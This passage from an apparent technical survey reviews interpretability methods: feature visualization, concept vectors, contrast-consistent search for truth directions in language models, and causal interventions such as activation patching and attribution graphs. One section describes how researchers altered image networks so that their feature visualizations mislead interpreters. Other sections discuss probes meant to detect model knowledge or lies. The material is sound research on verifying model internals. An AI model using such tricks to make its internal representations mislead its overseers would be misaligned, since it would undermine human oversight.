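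Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the image can be unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They altered InceptionV1 by adding a small circuit. It takes one unit $D$ that responds to donuts, another unit $F$ that responds to feathers, and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. A new unit $A$ combines them:

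$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big).$$

With a large constant $k$, the classifier switches off one half of the circuit. Here are some made-up activations with $k = 100$:

| Image | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic donut | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Synthetic feather | 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

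Geirhos and colleagues altered an image network so that unit $A$ detects feathers in photographs but its visualization shows a donut. When they gave every unit in the last layer a misleading visualization this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization resemble the Mona Lisa.

A second method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually excite units far more than photographs do, so the researchers added a component that stays inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. In ResNet-50, another image network, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

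Neither trick would change the relations measured on photographs. Unit $A$ still fires alongside the units that normally accompany feathers, so a co-activation test would indicate the right answer. But the first trick works against any test whose inputs a classifier can distinguish from photographs, and drawn curves on a plain background are easy to distinguish. The rotation test on photographs is therefore stronger evidence than the one on drawings.

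Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Cammarata and colleagues studied. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unaltered networks have a similar problem by checking whether they process visualizations along the same path as photographs. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should activate the same paw and whisker units as a photograph of a cat. This test also uses relations between features, in this case to evaluate the visualization.

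They used units in the last layer, where the correct answer is known because each unit stands for one category. They picked ten categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared the activations in every layer using rank correlation. They then put the results on a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{visualization}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}.$$

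Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between photographs of the same category, $s_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different categories, and $s_{\text{visualization}}$ is the average between photographs and visualizations of the same category. A score of 1 means that the visualizations are as similar to photographs of their category as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means that they are only as similar as photographs of a different category.

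The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Because visualizations look nothing like photographs, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would score as low. They used photographs from a collection that shares no categories with the training data. Photographs from the same category still resembled one another much more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

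I think the result is convincing about the pictures but somewhat overstates how differently the network processes them. The correlation compares activations position by position, so a visualization with cat faces scattered across it would score badly even if it activated all the right units in the wrong places. Photographs of one category tend to share a layout, which would raise their scores. Averaging each unit's activation over the image before comparing would show whether the difference lies in which units are active or only in where they are active.

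The result also concerns units at the very end of a deep network, whereas curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels. The evidence for curve detectors also includes more than visualizations, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining visualizations with other evidence. They point out that passing their check wouldn't be enough. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, the visualization for a grass unit might show cows on grass and still pass.

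Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no visualization of this kind can be reliable for an arbitrary network, because you can know where a function is highest and lowest and still know little about the rest of it. For example, if a unit's activation is 0 at one image and 1 at another, its activation halfway between them could still be 0 or already be 1. The proof covers the worst case, and real units can be easier to predict. In experiments they discuss, people who used visualizations to predict which of two photographs would excite a unit did better than chance, but they did better still when shown photographs that strongly excited it.

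### Testing concept vectors

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for its direction. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction that a linear probe finds for a concept such as stripes. Researchers then usually compute the TCAV score, which is the share of images in a category, such as "zebra", for which moving the activations slightly along the vector raises the network's score for that category.

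Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested three things that people tend to assume about these vectors. The first is that a concept's vectors in two layers mean the same thing. If $f$ is the computation from the earlier layer to the later one, then adding the vector before or after $f$ should have the same result:

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2.$$

In ResNet-50, the "striped" vectors failed, but by less than random vectors did. Even a later vector optimised to match the earlier one left some error.

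A real feature would almost always fail this test too, so failing it isn't evidence against a feature. For example, if a layer consists of a single ReLU, adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 when the input is 2 but leaves the output at 0 when the input is −3. No single $v_2$ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact agreement requires $f$ to be linear, except for a component that repeats with period $v_1$.

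Their looser test, which is more useful, checks whether the TCAV scores in different layers fall on the same side of the score for random vectors. If $p$ is the share of layers above that baseline, the consistency score is $|2p - 1|$, which is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. Across 16 concepts and six categories in ResNet-50, the average was 0.868. If each of the eight layers fell on either side at random, the average would be about 0.27. Still, 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least two of the eight layers disagreed with the rest.

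The second assumption is that a vector represents only the concept in its label. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. In the first version of the data, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" vectors rose with each version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

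In the second version, the category "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, but "red" also got a high TCAV score. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The relation between the two vectors was real and came from training, but it made an irrelevant concept appear to influence the classification.

In a further example, on skin cancer, vectors passed one relational test and failed another. Nicolson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and made vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs pushed the network towards "malignant", as a doctor would expect.

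But classifiers trained against random images were only 50–65% accurate. Training them against images without the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but vectors for opposite concepts then often became each other's closest match. The vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and zero or less with every other concept. This is probably because both classifiers shared the same negative examples, so both vectors point away from those images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support an interpretation. Neither consistency across layers nor agreement with medical knowledge had revealed the problem.

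The third assumption is that a concept's vector doesn't depend on where the concept appears. Training on images with stripes only on the left gave a vector for stripes on the left. For a category that required striped triangles on the left, that vector had a high TCAV score, while the vector for stripes on the right often scored no better than random vectors. Both vectors represented the network accurately, since it treated the two sides differently. Someone who expected a real "stripes" feature to work the same everywhere would have wrongly rejected them.

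### Vision transformers

Much recent work on image models uses vision transformers, such as DINOv2, which treat patches as tokens. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that these networks have no explicit architectural bias towards equivariance. Moving an object across the picture is therefore a more informative test for them than for InceptionV1, because if a feature follows the object, that behaviour must have been learned.

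Nicolson and colleagues repeated their position test on one vision transformer. The TCAV scores again differed between left and right, but by much less than in ResNet-50. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only the artificial images. Most of the relational evidence from larger transformers comes from SAEs, as with the co-activation patterns in DINOv2.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies feature visualization to vision transformers. Its method limits how far the generated image can depart from the overall statistics of photographs, and produces pictures for both the outputs and the intermediate layers. *VITAL* (2025) goes further by adjusting the generated image until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of real images.

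This addresses the fault Geirhos and colleagues found, but it also makes their check easier to pass. An image optimised to match photographs in certain layers will probably score well in those layers, whether or not it shows what the unit responds to. A fairer test would score the image in layers the optimisation didn't use, then measure whether people can use it to predict which new photographs will excite the unit.

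## Logical consistency and the search for a truth feature

Negating a true sentence should make it false. If a language model has a feature that represents truth, that feature should therefore have opposite values on "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". Researchers usually find a feature first and check its relations afterwards, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the relation to search for the feature. They looked for a direction whose values on a statement and its negation add up to one. They hoped to recover knowledge represented in a model even when its answers are false, without using human labels.

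### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes/no questions. For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and records the model's activation at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove this difference from the activations, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations.

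A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, written $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two numbers add up to one. The second, for confidence, stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Here are three possible pairs of readings for "Are cats mammals?":

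| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85 in the first row, so its answer is "Yes". Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 would reverse the answer but leave the loss at 0.05, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to decide without labels.

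They argued that truth has to satisfy these constraints and that few other features in a language model are likely to. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

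### Any yes/no property can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the constraints rule out almost nothing. Their first theorem concerns any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

The consistency term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, which is also zero because one of the two numbers is always zero. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer to every question is $h$.

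A second theorem covers probes whose readings lie strictly between 0 and 1, as real ones do. Given any such probe and any pattern of answers, one can build another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The swap of 0.9 and 0.2 shows why, since one could make such a swap on only some questions.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, or even that a linear probe on a model's activations can match them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe can often match them on a small training set, because with more dimensions than activations it can normally fit any pattern that splits the questions evenly. But a probe that fitted letter counts this way would probably have a high loss on new questions. The more serious rivals to truth are properties that the model does represent, because those would carry over to new questions as truth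 would.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues looked for such rivals in three models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared CCS with two methods that have no consistency rule: PCA on the differences within pairs and a standard clustering algorithm.

The first experiment's task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

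A direction that detected only "Banana" would fail the consistency term, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and would give both the same reading. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "Banana" with "positive". Suppose that along some direction the "positive" text reads 3 higher than the "negative" one in Banana prompts and 1 higher in Shed prompts. Subtracting the averages removes a difference of 2 from every pair, leaving +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. The two texts in each pair then have opposite readings, as they should along a truth direction, so this direction can satisfy the consistency term.

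The second experiment replaced the random words with a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. The direction may represent whether the two opinion words in the prompt match rather than Alice's opinion, since either feature would give the same result.

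In the third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text. The prompt only described her as someone who disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company. Nearly half the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answers on company texts but did well on other topics. PCA and clustering were mostly unaffected. This result is the least secure, because Laurito and colleagues failed to reproduce it on three other models.

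Prompts a researcher might naturally choose also affected the results. On questions designed around common misconceptions, all three methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal, careful answers. Laurito and colleagues saw the same effect on another dataset. PCA's score rose from 66% to 79%, but a probe trained with labels scored 81% with or without the instruction. The information was therefore available under every prompt, and the instruction seems to have made it more prominent.

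### Which part of the loss does the work

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They took this as a sign that the consistency rule contributes little. This is weak evidence on its own, because two different methods will also agree more often than independent ones if they tend to get the same questions wrong.

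Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, averaged results over five datasets and several models. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was 71% accurate and PCA 73%, although the directions they found had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17. Random directions scored 64%, partly because researchers choose the sign that gives higher accuracy for these directions too. Most of the information therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, which already separate the two answers to each question, rather than from the CCS loss.

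Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS normally worked well, removing the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, lowered average accuracy only from 96% to 94%. Removing the confidence term lowered it to 65%.

A direction along which the activations barely vary is trivially consistent, because all its readings are close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about one. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and in well-made contrast pairs truth is often among the directions that vary most. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their version also ranks all the candidate directions instead of returning only one.

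The ranking explained why CCS did little better than guessing on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. Both directions were consistent, and the researchers could tell which was which only by reading examples and checking against the labels.

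### Removing distractions

Laurito and colleagues try to remove rival features before the search begins. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between "Yes" and "No", including truth. They then cluster these averages and subtract the means separately within each cluster. In the example above, Banana and Shed prompts would form two clusters, and the differences of 3 and 1 would both become zero.

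On Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words in the prompts, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. PCA improved from 51% to 81% with random words but hardly changed with Alice's opinion. The repair did not reduce sensitivity to prompts. It also can't remove a rival feature that, like truth, differs between the two texts, such as the pleasantness of the answers in COPA, because averaging hides both from the clustering.

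Later methods look for more than agreement under negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing in a test designed to defeat it, where the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. This shows that consistency can't determine which concept a researcher has in mind, though no method could be expected to infer such an arbitrary preference.

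In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on more realistic distractions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods dropped by over 10 percentage points. The drop was usually less than 5 points for extra punctuation and less than 2 for a change of tense. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from easier tasks, helped only sometimes.

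They also mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. The methods gave the opinions scores about as extreme as those for the maths. A researcher who checked only a probe's confidence and consistency would not have known that, for the opinions, there was no fact to find.

### Truth directions on new statements

If statements are labeled true or false, a researcher can train a truth probe on one kind of statement and test it on another. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount a study in which they tested probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts. Accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences to the test.

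Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced such failures through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

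A probe that tracks whether a city and country belong together would score "Paris is not in France" high and "Paris is not in Australia" low. It detects that association reliably, but it is wrong to call it a truth probe. A negation test exposes the mistake because the probe's scores don't reverse when someone adds "not". By the middle layers, the probes trained on plain sentences also worked on negated ones.

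Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama 2 for whether a statement is true, whether it would be true with any "not" removed, and whether the statement contains a "not". Their method guarantees that these directions are perpendicular, but not that each matches a recognisable property.

Probes still transferred poorly under other changes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested them on lists of five. The AUROC was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore represented the truth of these statements to some extent, but along a different direction. The longer sentences might also have contributed to the poor transfer. For simple facts, a probe trained on prompts that asked the model whether the statement was correct was almost perpendicular to the one trained without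 that question.

Truth probes trained on plain text sometimes work in conversations too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that such probes had an AUROC of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another when the same kind of statement appeared in chat format. But *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes worked well on short conversations ending in a lie and very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier.

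### Rivals that obey every law of logic

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation a belief. One of them, coherence, requires more than agreement under negation. The readings must also satisfy the laws of probability, stay consistent when a statement is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "A and B". They argue that coherence alone is too weak, because properties such as "true in some other possible world" or "believed by most Westerners" could also satisfy it.

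An extra constraint helps only if the rival violates it, and rivals differ in this respect:

| Rival to truth | "A" and "not A" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| The question has an even number of letters | Passes, by the first theorem | Usually fails |
| Most people believe it | Passes if everyone has an opinion | Can fail |
| It is true in a fully described fictional world | Passes | Passes |
| A logically consistent character believes it | Passes | Passes |

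A majority can believe A and a majority can believe B without a majority believing both, because different people can make up each majority. For example, if the first and second of three people believe A, and the second and third believe B, only the second believes both.

The last two rivals would pass any further test of logic. Ten unrelated statements can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and each combination gives consistent truth values to every statement built from those ten with "and", "or" and "not", so logic alone can't determine which combination matches the actual world.

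Most of those combinations don't matter, because no model represents them. In 2022 Burns suggested that only a few truth-like features would remain and that researchers could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides some evidence for this. It found a direction that separates falsehoods people believed in a past era from ones they didn't, and that direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

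Passing many small tests of coherence doesn't guarantee overall coherence either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the conditions under which a model's probabilities for two propositions could come from one joint distribution, and notes that every pair can meet them even when no joint distribution fits the whole set. Suppose a model gives A, B and C a probability of 50% each, and is certain that any two of them have opposite truth values. Each pair is coherent on its own, but the three together are not, because at least two of them must have the same truth value.

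Incoherence is more informative. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability judgments of seven leading models obey the law of total probability,

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B).$$

The models differed about 4.5-fold in coherence, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong. These results concern the models' answers, not their internal features, but coherence should be a similarly one-sided test for a probe. A truth feature has to be roughly coherent, so failing the test badly is evidence that the probe hasn't found one, while passing doesn't rule out other coherent features.

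Herrmann and Levinstein's other conditions exclude some of these rivals. Accuracy on settled facts rules out most fictional worlds, and uniformity, which requires the same direction to work across subjects, rules out a probe that works only for cities. Neither excludes a well-informed character who is wrong only about questions that were not tested. The fourth condition, that the model uses the representation to produce its output, does not exclude this character either, because a model writing the character's lines would use the character's beliefs.

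## Causal effects of one feature on another

Researchers have to change a representation and see what else changes to find out whether a model uses it. A causal relation between features is consistent if changing feature A changes feature B, or the model's output, in the predicted way across many varied inputs. For example, a "plural subject" feature should make plural verbs more likely whether the subject is "teachers" or "lorries", and it should not affect the verb's tense.

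### Ablation, steering and interchange

Suppose a model has a latent A, named "plural subject", and a latent B in a later layer, named "plural verb next". The prompt is either "The teachers" or "The teacher", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". In this made-up model,

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A - 2), \qquad m = B - 3.$$

| Intervention | Prompt | A | B | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
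| None | The teachers | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| None | The teacher | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Ablation to zero | The teachers | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Ablation to the average | The teachers | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Steering by 1 | The teacher | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Steering by 8 | The teacher | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Interchange | The teacher | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Ablation shows what a latent contributes on a prompt where it is active. Researchers set the latent either to zero or to its average, and the choice affects the result. In this example, the model's odds in favor of "is" are about 20 to 1 when the latent is set to zero and less than 3 to 1 when it is set to its average.

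Steering adds a chosen amount to a latent. Adding 1 to A has no effect, because B responds only when A exceeds 1. Adding 8 makes "are" about 60,000 times as likely as "is", although neither prompt produces odds above 20 to 1 without steering.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies a value from a run on another prompt. Copying A from "The teachers" into "The teacher" raises $m$ from −3 to 3. This change of 6 is A's indirect effect:

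$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid A = A_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The copied value is one the model really produces, although it may never produce it together with the rest of that activation.

### Sparse feature circuits

Measuring every latent's indirect effect this way would take a separate run for each. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects from gradients instead. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in A by the slope of $m$ at A's original value. In the example, this gives 0 instead of 6, because B doesn't respond when A is near zero. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values gives 1.6, which makes the estimate 6.4. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they used the average.

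They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and built a circuit from the latents with the largest effects and the strongest estimated links between them. The SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and the circuits included this error as extra nodes. To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

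where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model.

The task was to match verbs to subjects in four kinds of sentence. On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of latents, because a single error node can carry as much information as many neurons. Removing the error nodes from the model's main pathway severely damaged performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also argues that circuits made of neurons can be small.

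The faithfulness score tests which nodes belong in the circuit but not the links between them. If A and B each affect the output separately, a false link from A to B doesn't change the score.

Marks and colleagues interpreted one small circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, some detected the boundaries of the clause, and some promoted a verb form. Much of this circuit reappeared for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", as it should if the mechanism is real. But the interpreted circuit, which had 86 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the interpretation covers about a fifth of what the model does on this task.

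### Links on one prompt

Anthropic's attribution graphs measure the links directly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) with a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the SAE. Its latents read the activation at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 10 million latents, the replacement for the small model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

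For a given prompt, they add the replacement's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The link from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. If one source has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5. The target's input, before its activity threshold, is exactly the sum of all such links.

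Ameisen and colleagues point out that steering experiments confirm direct links between features almost automatically, because these links are fixed linear effects once attention is frozen. A stronger test is whether a change in feature A that affects feature B goes on to affect feature C and the output as predicted.

One such test used the addition 36 + 59. In Haiku's graph, one path computes the approximate size of the answer and another computes its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the latents for 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The results therefore support the separation into two paths more strongly than the detailed prediction of the last digit.

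Over 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. That is fairly good, but the calculation used absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the replacement and original models responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

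Freezing attention can hide the most interesting step in a model's computation. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so showing that a relation is consistent requires many graphs, which can be hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They usually deal with this by grouping similar latents by hand, but a researcher who can choose a new group for each prompt can make a relation look more stable than it is.

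### Links read off the weights

Part of the link between two latents doesn't depend on the prompt. This part, the virtual weight, is the dot product of what the source writes and what the target reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

where the sum covers the layers from the source up to the target. It seems to offer exactly what relational evidence needs, a link that holds for every input.

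Many virtual weights never do anything. Millions of latents share a space with only thousands of dimensions, so their directions overlap by chance. If a latent has 10 million possible partners with random directions in 2,048 dimensions, we should expect one of them to have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.11 with it. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest weights of a latent that promotes names of games, many led to latents with no clear connection to games. Even among the top millionth of positive weights in a larger sample, a significant proportion connected latents that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

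An interference weight can still pass a steering test. If the source and target features never fire together, the weight has no effect on ordinary text. But a researcher who artificially activates the source will increase the target's activation, as the weight predicts.

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the source's average activity, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is more active:

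$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Here are three made-up sources for the same target:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activity when the target is active | Filtered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes fires with it | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fires strongly almost everywhere | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |

The filter removes the interference but ranks the least specific source highest. Ameisen and colleagues found that it made many tiny virtual weights large. It also brings back the weaknesses of co-activation, because two latents that fire in the same kind of text get a higher score whatever the weight between them means. The filter can also hide inhibition. If one latent always silences another, the two never fire together, and their filtered weight is zero.

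Restricting the search to a narrow task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran every addition of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only latents that were active on at least ten of these 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining links made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed latents that promote answers ending in 5. Unlike most tasks, addition lets researchers test every case. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on ordinary text instead, they mislabelled some of these latents.

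### How much effects vary between inputs

An average can make an intervention look more consistent than it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied GPT-2 on the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Sutter and colleagues later used. The model has to choose the name that appears only once, and it does this partly by tracking whether that name came first or second. They copied in the name-order signal from a sentence with the names reversed, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

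They did this in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. One direction came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the activation's component along it changes the output as intended. The other was the direction that the name-copying attention heads were most sensitive to. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed.

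| Part copied | Average reduction | Sentences on which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction | 141% | 75% |
| Direction the heads are most sensitive to | 112% | 45% |

In the last row, the average effect is large enough to reverse the model's preference, yet the answer changed on fewer than half of the sentences. Averaging percentages exaggerates this gap, because a sentence on which the model barely preferred either name can produce a huge percentage. Still, a reader who saw only the average would expect the intervention to work far more often than it did. Effects can vary even more between concepts, as they did when Deng and colleagues swapped groups of latents for countries and for verbs.

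Uneven effects alone don't count against a feature. In the teacher example, adding 1 to A has no effect when A starts at 0 but raises $m$ by 2 when A starts at 1. If a researcher can predict from A's starting value which sentences will show an effect, the variation is evidence for the proposed relation. Unpredicted variation is more of a problem, particularly if the effect sometimes has the wrong sign.

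Researchers also choose how strongly to steer. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. Setting a latent to zero often changed the output too little, so they reversed its activity instead. For one latent in an acronym, they needed five times its original activity in the negative direction. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These choices help reveal weak mechanisms, but they also make an artifact more likely to pass the test.

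### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also found that an intervention can change the output as intended without touching the mechanism the model uses. They explain this with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

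Suppose the input is 1, and we want to copy in the value 5 from another run. The obvious way is to copy $h_3$, which changes the output to 5. But we can also patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the original activation gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

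The result is the same, although $v$ does not include $h_3$. The variation in $h_1$ determined how far to move along $v$, and because $v$ also points along $h_2$, the move switched $h_2$ on. Lamsiyah and colleagues warned that a successful intervention can mislead because of this effect.

Makelov and colleagues then trained a DAS direction in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the name task. Patching along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%. If the MLP carried the signal, patching the whole MLP should have reduced the preference at least as much, but it increased the preference by 8%.

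An MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in this disconnected space lowered the reduction from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same kind of test on the DAS direction in the residual stream lowered its effect only from 141% to 128%.

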